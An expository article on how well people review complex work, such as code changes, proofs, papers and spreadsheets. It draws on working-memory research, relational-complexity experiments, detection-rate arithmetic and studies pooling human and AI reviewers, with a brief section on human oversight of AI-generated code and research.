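# Human review of complex work: working memory, interacting parts and the oversight of AI

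## What reviewing complex work involves and how it is measured

In a review, someone other than the author reads and checks a piece of work, usually before anyone relies on it. Software teams review changes to a program before adding them, journals send papers to referees, and mathematicians read one another's proofs. People now also review the work of AI systems, which produce a great deal of it. Much of the work people review has parts that depend on one another, so a reviewer can approve work that is broken even after finding each part sound. How well people cope as the number of these parts grows is an empirical question, which psychologists, software engineers and AI researchers describe in different terms.

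A small change to a text editor lets users drag the columns in its file-list window into a new order. The change adds a method (a named piece of code that other code can run) to one file, which updates the program's record of the columns to match the screen. The method begins `columnMoved(int from, int to)`, so it expects the old position first and the new position second. Another file runs this method whenever a user drags a column, but its line `columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex())` gives the new position first. If a user drags column 2 to position 5, the program records that column 5 moved to position 2. Each file looks right when read alone. The compiler, which translates the code and rejects some kinds of mistake, doesn't catch this one because both positions are whole numbers and it accepts them in either order.

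For an experiment on how developers review code, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, planted this mistake in code from the open-source editor jEdit. They also planted two mistakes in the method's own checks on `from` and `to`, which a careful reader can spot without looking at other code. The swapped arguments are a delocalized defect, meaning one that a reviewer can find, or find easily, only by combining knowledge of separate parts of the work. The definition needs the word "easily" because a programmer used to seeing "from" before "to" might become suspicious from the call alone and never open the other file. Classifying a defect as delocalized therefore takes some judgement, and two of the experimenters classified the defects independently before comparing their answers.

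### What the reviewer has to hold in mind

To catch the swap by comparison, the reviewer reads the method's first line, remembers "old, then new" while moving to the other file, and checks the call against it. Remembering and checking both use working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information while thinking. *Theoretical basis for code presentation* (Speicher and Chandrasekar, 2025) likens it to a workbench. Unrehearsed information lasts 15 to 20 seconds there, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, so the reviewer may forget the order if there is other code to read in between.

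Psychologists measure the size of this store in chunks, which are groups of items that a person has learned to treat as one. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* contrasts seven unrelated digits with the string 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks for anyone who recognises the groups. Similarly, an experienced programmer may take in the whole call to `columnMoved` as a single thought, "update the record of the columns", and have room left for the rest of the change.

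Halford, Wilson and Phillips point out in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* that a person who has chunked several things temporarily loses access to the relations between them. Their example is velocity. A driver can read it as one number on a dial, but the dial does not show how velocity depends on distance and time. To reason about that, the driver has to unpack the number again. In the column change, the order of the arguments is inside the chunk. If the theory is right, the chunking that makes long changes readable could also hide a mistake in that order.

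Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on a particular person's working memory. Baum and colleagues give the example of mental addition, where more digits make a sum more demanding, but an older student can manage sums that a young child making the same effort cannot. Speicher and Chandrasekar distinguish load caused by the difficulty of the material from load caused by distractions such as confusing wording. In the example of the swapped arguments, comparing the two orders is part of the material's difficulty, while scrolling back to find where the method began is avoidable load that a review tool could remove by placing the two lines side by side.

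Halford and colleagues propose measuring how tangled a problem is by its relational complexity, the number of variables that a person must consider together to make one judgement. In their example of choosing a restaurant, if only money matters, there are two variables, the money and the choice. If the importance of the occasion changes how much the money matters, there are three, and if hunger alters the effect of both, there are four. They put the limit for adults at about four variables, and call it a soft limit. A task is only as complex as its hardest step, however many steps it has, so counting peas in a box has low complexity because each of its many steps is easy.

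By this measure the swapped arguments are simple, because the reviewer has to consider only two variables when checking whether the first value in the call means the same as the first parameter name in the method. The mistake is hard to catch because the value and the name are in different files and nothing prompts anyone to compare them.

Now suppose that a setting in a third file, when switched on, makes the method read its arguments in reverse, so that the swapped call becomes the correct one. Whether the call is right now depends on three variables, and no two of them are enough to settle it. A patient reviewer can still avoid considering all three together by first deciding whether the two orders match, then remembering only that answer while looking up the setting. Halford and colleagues call this segmentation. The corresponding idea in the review of larger work is decomposition, which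 means splitting the work, or the question of whether it is right, into parts that people can judge separately. Recombination means using the verdicts on the parts to reach a verdict on the whole. It is trivial in this example, provided the reviewer knows that the setting exists.

### How researchers score a review

The most common measure is the detection rate, the share of defects that a reviewer finds. A reviewer who reports the swapped arguments and one of the two faulty checks has found two defects out of three, or 67%. Researchers can calculate this rate only if they know how many defects there are. Nobody knows that total in everyday review, so researchers plant the defects themselves.

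Defects found per hour measures speed, and it can rise when the detection rate, the share of defects found, falls. Suppose a change contains three defects. One reviewer finds two of them in ten minutes, while another skims the change in three minutes and finds one. The second reviewer's rate is 20 defects per hour, compared with 12 for the first, but their detection rate is half as high.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as finding a defect. Baum and colleagues counted a remark if it was in the right place and could have alerted the code's author to the problem. A complaint about style on the right line did not count, and several remarks about the same defect counted as one.

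Reviewers can also raise false alarms, which are reported defects that are not defects. The experimenters told participants to add a remark whenever they suspected something, even if they were unsure. Such an instruction tends to raise both detection and false alarms without making anyone better at telling good code from bad. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person separates defective work from sound work, from bias, which is how readily the person reports a defect. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same framework to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

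*Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) gives the standard definitions of the two rates the framework needs. The hit rate, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of cases where there was something to find. The false alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases where there was nothing. These rates suit tasks in which the reviewer accepts or rejects whole pieces of work. They suit open-ended searches less well, because nobody can say how many places in a program contain no defect. Researchers then have to use the number of false alarms, or their share of all remarks, instead.

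For accept-or-reject verdicts the usual score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 changes, of which 50 have a defect. H is the share of defective changes that the reviewer rejects and F the share of sound changes that the reviewer rejects, so

accuracy = ½ × H + ½ × (1 − F) = ½ + ½ × (H − F).

A reviewer who cannot tell sound changes from flawed ones rejects both at the same rate on average, so H equals F and accuracy is 50%. This is true whether the reviewer tosses a coin, rejects everything or approves everything, but only because the set is balanced. If 90 of the 100 changes were sound, a reviewer who approved everything would score 90% without catching any of the 10 flawed ones.

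Chance looks very different when the reviewer has to say where the defect is. The column change shows 31 lines of new code. Someone who marks one line at random has about a 3% chance of hitting the line with the swapped arguments, and in the longest change in the same experiment, with 490 lines, the chance of hitting a given line falls to 0.2%. Even a lucky hit would not count unless the remark also made sense. (A reviewer could mark every line, but the false alarms would give that away.)

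A figure such as 30% therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the task. It is worse than chance as accuracy on balanced verdicts, but may reflect considerable skill as a detection rate in a long program. A reviewer can also reach the correct verdict while missing an error, as when they reject the column change over a faulty check but never notice the swapped arguments.

### Collapse, gradual decline and reduced effort

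As work grows more complex, reviewers' performance could collapse or decline gradually. A collapse is a fall in accuracy to about chance, or in detection to about zero, over a small rise in complexity. A gradual decline is a steady fall with no threshold. If successive versions of the column change required two, three, four, five and then six places in the code to agree, detection rates of 80, 78, 75, 5 and 0% would be a collapse, while rates of 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40% would be a gradual decline. The difference matters greatly in practice because organisations could keep work below a threshold, but with a gradual decline they would have to trade complexity against reviewers' performance.

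Distinguishing a sharp threshold from a gradual decline takes more than one small task and one large one, because two points fit either shape. Averages can also mislead: if every reviewer has a sharp threshold but the thresholds differ, the group average will slope gently downwards and look like a gradual decline. In real programs, size and complexity tend to rise together, so much so that Baum and colleagues do not treat them separately. A fall in detection on longer changes could therefore come from the relations between the parts or just from the number of lines.

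A rival explanation is that reviewers may be able to understand the defect but put too little effort into finding it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer of an AI system needs self-control, fitting intentions and the power to change something, as well as enough knowledge of the situation. A reviewer who knows how `columnMoved` works can still fail by approving the change unread at the end of a long day. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list deficits of attention and motivation among the reasons people miss warning signs, and add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

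The two kinds of failure produce the same scores. The obvious way to tell them apart is to keep the change fixed and vary the time or the reward. If detection improves, the reviewers had not hit a fixed ceiling on that change. Working memory may still have played a part, because a reviewer with more time can write down the order of the arguments, or check them one by one, and so rely on it less. Complexity might also reduce effort directly. Before running their experiment, Baum and colleagues reasoned that a demanding change could make reviewers slow down or discourage them into skimming.

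### Where people judge AI work

The same measures apply when the author is an AI system. During training, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers turn those ratings into the reward that shapes its later behaviour. A rater who misses the swapped arguments in the column change rewards the model for that mistake.

People also approve code before it goes into use and decide whether to accept research, including experiments and proofs done largely by AI. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a human supervises,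 corrects its course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues observe that this definition does not require the human to understand what the AI did.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge well unaided. Bodkin and colleagues trace one definition to Amodei and colleagues in 2016, who were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight, and another to Bowman and colleagues in 2022, who were concerned with supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A remedy for a shortage of attention may do little for a shortage of ability, and vice versa. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is about ability, specifically how to give accurate training supervision on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a potential dependency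 trap, in which people want AI most where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, yet need human judgement to be confident that the AI is reliable there. Bodkin and colleagues expect attention to be the first limit, with the volume of output threatening to overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

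## How many related variables a person can reason about at once

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller popularised the best-known estimate of working memory's capacity by summarising evidence that people can briefly remember about seven chunks. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, writes that Miller meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. After comparing a wide range of experiments, Cowan put the limit at about four chunks on average.

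The two figures differ because people regroup what they hear into chunks, so an experimenter who counts single digits will overestimate how many items they can hold. Cowan therefore relies on experiments that make regrouping difficult, for example by presenting too much information at once. He also accepts it as evidence of a limit when performance changes abruptly above a certain number of items.

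Psychologists have not fully settled the number. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared Cowan's four units with a rival model by Juan Pascual-Leone that allows seven. They considered whether the gap could be due to how long people see the material, or to the task's procedure also taking up working memory. In their first three experiments, long and brief presentations of the same kind of figure gave the same average capacity, so viewing time did not explain the gap there. If the procedure does take up working memory, a reviewer who is trying to remember what to check for has less left for the code.

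### Holding items and relating them

Remembering four things is easier than working out how four things affect one another. When someone adds 79 and 86 mentally, they add 9 and 6 to get 15, then keep the 5 in mind while they add the tens. Keeping the 5 in mind is storage, while adding 9 and 6 is processing because the two numbers jointly determine the result. Halford and colleagues, who give this example, argue that the important limit on reasoning is the number of things that can jointly determine a single decision, not the number of items stored.

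Even plain memory tests show some of this difference. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people remember lists of words and then tested them on a word picked at random. Longer lists led to more errors, but the wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. As lists grew, people still knew which words they had seen but lost track of where each word belonged, a link Oberauer calls a binding.

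This kind of forgetting would make a reviewer miss the swapped arguments in the column change, since they can remember both positions and forget which comes first.

### Two, three and four variables

In the theory of relational complexity, "larger than" relates two variables. To judge whether a mountain is larger than a molehill, a person needs to know both things and their order, since swapping them makes a true statement false.

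Ranking three people means relating three variables. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, Halford and colleagues' reply to their commentators, gives the example of John, who is smarter than Stan, and Tom, who is smarter than John. The first fact puts John first or second, and the second fact puts him second or third. A person has to combine both facts to work out that Tom is first, John second and Stan third.

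The reply uses proportion as its example of relating four variables. Whether 4/8 equals 12/24 depends on all four numbers. If the 24 becomes 48, the 4 has to become 2 to keep the two sides equal, and that value also depends on the 8 and the 12. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things, most five-year-olds can relate three, and young adults reach their limit at four.

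To check that 4/8 and 12/24 are in proportion, almost everyone works out that each is 0.5 instead of thinking about all four numbers at once. Each division relates three numbers, two that go in and one that comes out, so the hardest step involves three variables instead of four. This is segmentation, and a reviewer could use it on the column change and its setting. The other way to reduce the number of variables is chunking, as with the velocity dial.

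The reply points out that even with segmentation, a person who plans the two divisions, or wants to understand why they work, still has to grasp how all four numbers relate. It illustrates this with a puzzle from the educational psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? The answer is Wednesday, and most people find it surprisingly hard to work out. With Sunday as day 1 and tomorrow as x, the puzzle becomes x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which is easy for anyone who has learned to solve equations. Algebra supplies the order of the steps, but people solving the word version have to find it themselves, so they need some view of the whole problem before they have solved any of it. A reviewer who opens a long change with no obvious starting point is in a similar position.

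The wording of a problem can also prevent segmentation. Halford and colleagues give the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." English readers cannot tell who did what until they reach the end, and then they have to match three people to three verbs at once. The same facts are easy to follow when written as "The man saw the girl. The girl met the boy. The boy slept."

*Planning Following Stroke* describes a principle of cognitive economy, by which people tend to use the least complex representation that will complete the task. This is sensible when they know what the task requires, but a reviewer often doesn't, and may settle for a picture of the code too simple to show the defect.

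The theory also implies that a system's size is a poor guide to its complexity. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* argues against measuring a system by its total number of variables, because people who control one usually decide about one input at a time. A program with 500 variables may never require a reviewer to consider more than two of them together, while a three-line discount rule could require the reviewer to consider four.

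### The experiment with five-way interactions

To find the limit, researchers need problems that people can't easily chunk or segment. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues, 2005) used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with this kind of data. Each problem showed a bar graph of fictitious data on an everyday topic next to an incomplete written description, and participants had to choose the wording that matched the graph.

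One topic was people's preferences among cakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate fresh chocolate cake one point above frozen chocolate cake, but fresh carrot cake four points above frozen carrot cake. The preference for fresh cake is three points larger for carrot than for chocolate. This is a two-way interaction, and graphing it takes four bars. Now suppose that this difference is three points for iced cakes but only one point for plain ones. The interaction is then three-way, with eight bars. If the two-point gap between iced and plain cakes is larger for rich cakes than for low-fat ones, the interaction is four-way, with 16 bars. A fifth variable brings the number to 32.

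More variables normally mean more to read, so the experimenters kept the amount of text as equal as they could. They compared one three-way interaction, which has eight bars, with a pair of two-way interactions, which have eight bars in total. They also compared one four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions. If the single, larger interaction was still harder, the likely reason was that people had to relate more variables at once.

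Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way ones. The experimenters concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process. Confidence fell along with performance, according to *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a University of Queensland press release about the study. One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

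Falling confidence is fairly good news for review, because reviewers who know they are lost can say so. But in the same release, Halford warned of workers who face too many variables and fall back on a simplified version of the task. In the column change with the extra setting, such a reviewer would compare the two orders of arguments but forget the setting, and might well reach the wrong verdict, perhaps without feeling any doubt.

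Experienced people had some success with four variables and none with five. Some of that drop may have come from the extra reading, because the five-way graph had twice as many bars as the four-way one.

The number four also depends on how the variables are counted. In their earlier paper, Halford and colleagues treated an experiment with two factors as a relation between three variables, since the outcome varies too. By that rule, a four-way interaction relates five variables. The cake descriptions encouraged people to treat "prefers fresh to frozen" as one thing, which merges the outcome with the first factor and brings the count back to four. So the participants at the supposed limit of four were probably already using some chunking.

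A more important limitation for review is that the task deliberately restricts decomposition, though it does not rule it out. Someone with a pencil could read the heights of all 32 bars, subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and continue until one number was left. That takes 31 subtractions, none of which relates more than three numbers, and the final number gives the size and direction of the five-way interaction. A schoolchild could do this without understanding the result. The 2005 experiment therefore measured how complex an interaction people can take in as a whole, not how complex a claim they can check with a reliable procedure.

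### A partial repeat with students

Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, reused the cake problems with 86 college students, who rated their prior knowledge of interactions at about 3 out of 9. Each problem had four possible answers, so guessing would produce 25% correct. The students first did one of two versions of a warm-up with analogies. The version did not detectably affect accuracy, so the percentages below combine both groups.

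| Problem | Bars | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 8 | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 16 | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 16 | 72% | 65 seconds |

With the number of bars held constant, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points from two-way to three-way interactions and by about 12 from three-way to four-way. The decline was gradual over the range tested, and 72% is far above guessing, even though these students had much less background than the original participants. Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the fall to chance.

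Between the two middle rows, the number of bars doubles but the number of interacting variables stays the same. The students took longer with more bars, but their accuracy stayed at 84%. Practice may explain some of this, since the problems with 16 bars came second. Still, the result suggests that people can make up for extra volume by taking more time more easily than they can make up for extra relations.

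In another of their experiments, 220 students put letters in order from statements such as "B < G", without taking notes. They averaged 9.7 out of 10 with three letters and 9.5 with four. Adding the fourth letter lowered scores by between one and two percentage points, compared with 12 for the same step in the cake problems. Relational complexity theory can account for the difference. Halford and colleagues explain in their reply, when discussing longer lists, that a person can insert one letter at a time and never has to consider more than three in a single decision. Someone who knew only the number of variables in each problem would have expected similar drops.

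### Chemistry examinations

A sharp fall also appears in school examinations. Redish (2012), in *The role of context and culture in teaching physics*, describes a graph from a 1996 lecture by the chemistry educator Alex Johnstone. It shows how 22,000 Scottish sixteen-year-olds did on examination questions about the mole, the unit chemists use for counting molecules. Each question was given a total, which added up the pieces of information provided, the further pieces pupils had to recall and the steps they had to carry out. Pupils' success dropped sharply when this total reached six.

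Suppose a question asks how many grams of water form when 4 grams of hydrogen burn. The pupil is given one number, the 4 grams, and has to recall three facts: the equation for the reaction, the mass of a mole of hydrogen and the mass of a mole of water. The pupil then takes three steps, converting grams of hydrogen to moles, finding the moles of water and converting those to grams. The score is the total, seven. But a pupil who remembers that burning hydrogen produces nine times its weight in water needs only that fact, the given number and one multiplication, for a score of three.

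In *The Development of a Predictive Theory of Science Education*, a doctoral thesis that Johnstone supervised, El-Banna (1987) tested the idea on individuals. El-Banna used separate psychological tests to measure each student's "holding-thinking space" and compared it with the demands of the questions. The students were 529 school pupils aged 16 and 440 students at Glasgow University. Performance fell as soon as the demand exceeded the space, and El-Banna reports the same pattern throughout the work, including further studies in the United States and Egypt.

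The drop appeared again with other students and in other countries, but these repetitions belonged to the same research programme and used its way of scoring questions. El-Banna writes that when theory and measurements disagreed, further investigation sometimes led to changes in the theory. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it makes the later agreement weaker evidence than if outsiders had tested its predictions on new questions.

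The sharp fall among the 22,000 pupils is odd, because the average should slope down gently if pupils have different capacities, as El-Banna's method assumes. It suggests that nearly all the pupils had the same limit, or that the questions with a score of six or more were harder for some other reason. They might have involved a type of calculation that many pupils had never learned properly.

The score also adds together things that pupils do not have to consider at the same time. A pupil can finish the first step before starting the second, and the given information stays on the examination paper. By Halford's definition, a question with many easy steps has low complexity, so the chemistry results do not directly support a limit of four related variables. They may instead reflect the difficulty of working through a long solution. El-Banna found that dividing questions into parts was one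 way to reduce the load, which suggests that some pupils who failed knew the chemistry. But a divided question also shows pupils which steps to take, so it removes some of the planning too.

### Objections and other ways of measuring

The most damaging objection to relational complexity is that it is too flexible. Pascual-Leone complained that "chunking and segmentation turn into theoretical loopholes for explaining away empirical anomalies". If people succeed on a problem that seems to relate six variables, a defender can always say that they must have chunked some of the variables or taken them in turn. Halford and colleagues reply that people cannot process interacting pieces of information separately, which limits how far they can segment a task. They also require researchers to independently verify a model of how people do the task before using it to predict difficulty.

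The reply is convincing for small laboratory problems such as ranking Tom, John and Stan, where psychologists know quite well what people do. But a reviewer can read 490 lines of code in many orders and skip any of them, and a model of that process would be far harder to build and verify. In such cases it is much easier to use the theory to explain a missed defect afterwards than to predict one.

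Sweller and colleagues have a related measure, element interactivity, which counts the elements a person must process together because they affect one another. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A cognitive load theory approach to defining and measuring task complexity*, argue that this count depends on what the person already knows as well as on the structure of the material. The two pupils with the hydrogen question show why. A piece of work therefore has no single level of complexity, so an organisation that wanted to keep the complexity of changes below some threshold would have to set that threshold for a particular kind of reader.

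*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) distinguishes relational complexity from operand complexity, which is the difficulty of working out which values belong in the relation. The swapped arguments relate only two variables, so the difficulty of catching them is closer to operand complexity, and a reviewer could miss them while staying well within a limit of four variables.

Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that skilled people can use long-term memory almost as if it were working memory. In their theory, experts store intermediate results in a well-learned structure, with cues that bring them back quickly. If they are right, a mathematician following a proof in their own field can quickly recall far more than four chunks.

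The academics in the 2005 experiment had plenty of practice with two-way interactions but very little with five-way ones, so they had not built up such structures for the harder problems. This may explain why they fell to chance despite being experienced readers of such graphs. A senior engineer reviewing a familiar program may be better placed than they were, but may be no better off with code that an AI system has organised in an unfamiliar way, since the stored structures would no longer fit.

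A different challenge comes from ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking developed by John Anderson and colleagues. In ACT-R, the items in a person's current goal share a limited supply of activation. Each added item leaves less for the rest, so retrieving the relevant facts becomes slower and more error-prone. The model has no fixed number of items at which reasoning must stop, so it fits a gradual decline more naturally than a collapse. Halford and colleagues object that limits on activation provide no general way to measure task complexity. That may be true, but it does not show that people have a threshold at four, and their phrase "soft limit" is compatible with either a gradual decline or a collapse.

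Finally, screens and paper help reviewers store information, but displaying information isn't enough to make it easy to relate. Du and Sun kept the text and graphs on the screen until the students answered, and the four-way problems were still harder than pairs of three-way ones. Objects that people can rearrange may help more. Halford and colleagues' reply describes children who learn one fact at a time about the order of some blocks and put each block in its place as they go. They never have to think about more than one relation at once, and do much better than children who have to combine the facts mentally. The children know where each new block belongs because the task presents the facts in a convenient order. A reviewer could use notes in the same way, by writing the method's first line above the call to `columnMoved`, but only after realising that those are the two lines in the change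 to put together.

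## How missed errors accumulate as parts and connections multiply

Reviewers can fail on large work without reaching the limit on how many variables they can relate at once. Suppose a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding any given defect, however large the work is, and finding one defect does not affect the chance of finding another. The chance of finding both of two defects is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. For a detection rate d and k defects, the chance of finding them all is dᵏ. With three defects, as in the column change, it is 22%, and with nine it is 1%. Someone who recorded only whether the work was free of defects after review would see almost complete failure with nine defects, although the reviewer is as good at finding each one as before.

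Reviewers find fewer than 60% of errors in some kinds of work. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which more than 400 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* read each of three articles containing nine deliberate major errors. On average they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine errors in each article, or about 30%. Under the model, a reviewer with that rate has 2 chances in 100,000 of finding all nine.

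A referee who only has to reject flawed work needs to find just one defect. If the chance of finding each defect is 60%, the chance of finding at least one of three is 94%, and more defects raise it further. Missed errors that accumulate are a problem mainly for people who fix what the review found and then rely on the result.

The number of defects usually grows with the size of the work. People who build spreadsheets leave errors in 2% to 5% of their formulas, according to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007). If 2% of formulas are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, each formula has a 0.8% chance of still being wrong after the review. A spreadsheet with 10 formulas would then have a 92% chance of being entirely right, one with 100 formulas a 45% chance, and one with 1,000 formulas a 0.03% chance.

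### Counting the connections

Delocalized defects add a further problem, because the number of places where they can occur grows faster than the number of parts. Each of n parts can pair with n − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to compare two parts and always notices when they don't fit together. The detection rate for such defects is then the share of pairs the reviewer has time to compare.

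| Parts | Pairs | Share compared in one hour | Share compared in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 105 | 57% | 100% |
| 20 | 190 | 32% | 63% |
| 40 | 780 | 8% | 15% |

With one hour, coverage is complete up to 11 parts and then starts to fall. With two hours, it starts to fall after 16 parts. The threshold depends on the time available, though the one-hour results alone could be mistaken for a limit on how many parts people can cope with.

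Most pairs of parts in a real program don't interact, and a reviewer who knows which ones do can skip the rest. But some defects involve more than two parts. To catch the one in the column change with the extra setting, a reviewer has to combine information from three places in the code, and 20 parts can form 1,140 different groups of three.

Grouping the parts reduces the number of checks. If the 20 parts form four modules of five, each module has 10 internal pairs, or 40 across all four. One check for each of the six pairs of modules brings the total to 46, which fits into the hour.

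This saving depends on the modules being nearly separate. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room settles at a single temperature within a few hours, but the rooms still differ from one another. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to describe what happens, because the rooms affect one another only through their overall temperatures.

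A single check between two modules works if a module affects the others only through something small that the reviewer can inspect, such as the signatures of the methods the other modules call. The extra setting in the column change breaks this condition because the signature `columnMoved(int from, int to)` is the same whether the setting is on or off.

If the connections were spread evenly over all 190 pairs, 150 of them (79%) would cross a boundary between modules. A reviewer whose six checks between modules missed these connections would have spent 46 minutes covering only the 40 internal pairs (21%). Comparing pairs at random for the same time would cover 24%. Worse, the reviewer who used modules has completed the plan and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Simon notes that when people organise information as an outline, detail about how the subparts of one part relate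 to those of another "has no place in the outline and is likely to be lost".

Simon's best-known illustration uses the same arithmetic as dᵏ. Two watchmakers build watches from 1,000 parts, and each part they add carries a 1% chance of an interruption that makes the unfinished piece fall apart. The one who assembles a watch in a single run succeeds about 44 times in a million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). The other builds stable groups of ten parts and completes a group in about nine out of ten attempts (0.99¹⁰). The second watchmaker does so much better because an interruption doesn't undo the finished groups. A reviewer's approval of a module is less secure, because a change elsewhere can make the module wrong even if no line of it changes.

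Simon argues that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, but concedes that people may fail to notice or understand systems that are not nearly decomposable. In software, the programmer decides how separate the parts are. A program's folders can look like modules even when the code in each depends heavily on code in the others.

### Adding reviewers

If r reviewers each find a given defect with probability d, independently of one another, they all miss it with probability (1 − d)ʳ, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − d)ʳ. When d is 60%, two reviewers find 84% of the defects and three find 94%. If a piece of work had nine defects, three such reviewers would have a 55% chance of finding them all, compared with 1% for one reviewer.

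Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 students look for eight planted errors in a spreadsheet. Working alone, they found 63% on average. They then met in groups of three, and the groups reported 83%. Three independent reviewers at 63% would together have found 95%, so the groups missed 17% of the errors instead of 5%. Each group did about as well as 1.8 independent reviewers.

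No group found an error through discussion that all its members had missed alone, and one group missed an error that a member had found alone. With 20 groups and eight errors each, that one miss hardly changes the average, so nearly all of the shortfall came from members missing the same errors.

This can happen even if the members don't influence one another, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose, with invented rates, that each student has a 95% chance of finding each of four easy errors and a 31% chance of finding each of four hard ones, which still averages 63%. Three students working separately would then find almost all the easy errors and 67% of the hard ones, or 84% overall, which is very close to Panko's result. One student's chance of finding all eight errors would be less than 1%, compared with 2.5% if every error had a 63% chance of being found. Both formulas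 are therefore too optimistic if they use an average detection rate when defects differ in difficulty.

*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports that inspectors find close to 90% of typing and pointing mistakes in short formulas, but far fewer errors in logic, mistakes in long formulas and omissions. Time also matters. The 60 students had to keep working for 45 minutes, but *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) describes another group who could stop when they felt they had done all they could. They stopped after 32 minutes on average and found 52% of the errors, so some of their misses probably came from stopping too soon.

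Evidence from software is mixed on whether larger teams find more defects. In an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono that Panko cites, individuals found 23% of planted defects and teams of three found 44%, compared with the 54% expected if each member's detections were independent. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* covers 88 inspections with randomly assigned teams of one, two or four experienced developers. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) report that changing the team size did not significantly affect the detection rate. They also found much unexplained variation, which could have hidden a modest gain, though probably not a rise from 60% to 97%, which four independent reviewers would achieve if each found 60% of defects.

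Even people who work separately can make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program without discussing it, then ran each version on a million tests. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. In one shared mistake, more than one programmer checking whether three points lie on a straight line forgot one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. The students were writing code, not reviewing it, but a reviewer who forgot the same angle would have approved the mistake.

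### Pooling AI reviewers

AI systems make it easy to add reviewers, but different systems also miss some of the same errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested eleven AI systems, counting some models twice because they ran with different settings. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all eleven together found 93. If their misses had been independent, together they would almost certainly have found all 100.

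All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about pre-registration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and about reporting every measure. To notice this, a reviewer has to compare the paper with what a complete one would contain, and nothing on the page prompts that comparison. Since people are also bad at finding omissions, adding a human reviewer may not catch these errors either.

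Pooling also produces more to read. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates, and the better systems tended to comment more. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were false alarms. Someone has to judge which ones identify real errors, and that takes up part of the effort saved in finding errors.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with papers from eight subject areas. The best system caught 71.6% of the planted errors. Combining six models raised this to 83.3%, but it would have reached about 99% if the models' misses had been independent.

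It is less clear whether running the same model again helps. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors, but did not vary the setting that controls how random their answers are. By contrast, the system in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) detected contradictions better as its developers pooled more of its reviews, up to six. The second review usually helped most, which is consistent with the formula for independent reviewers.

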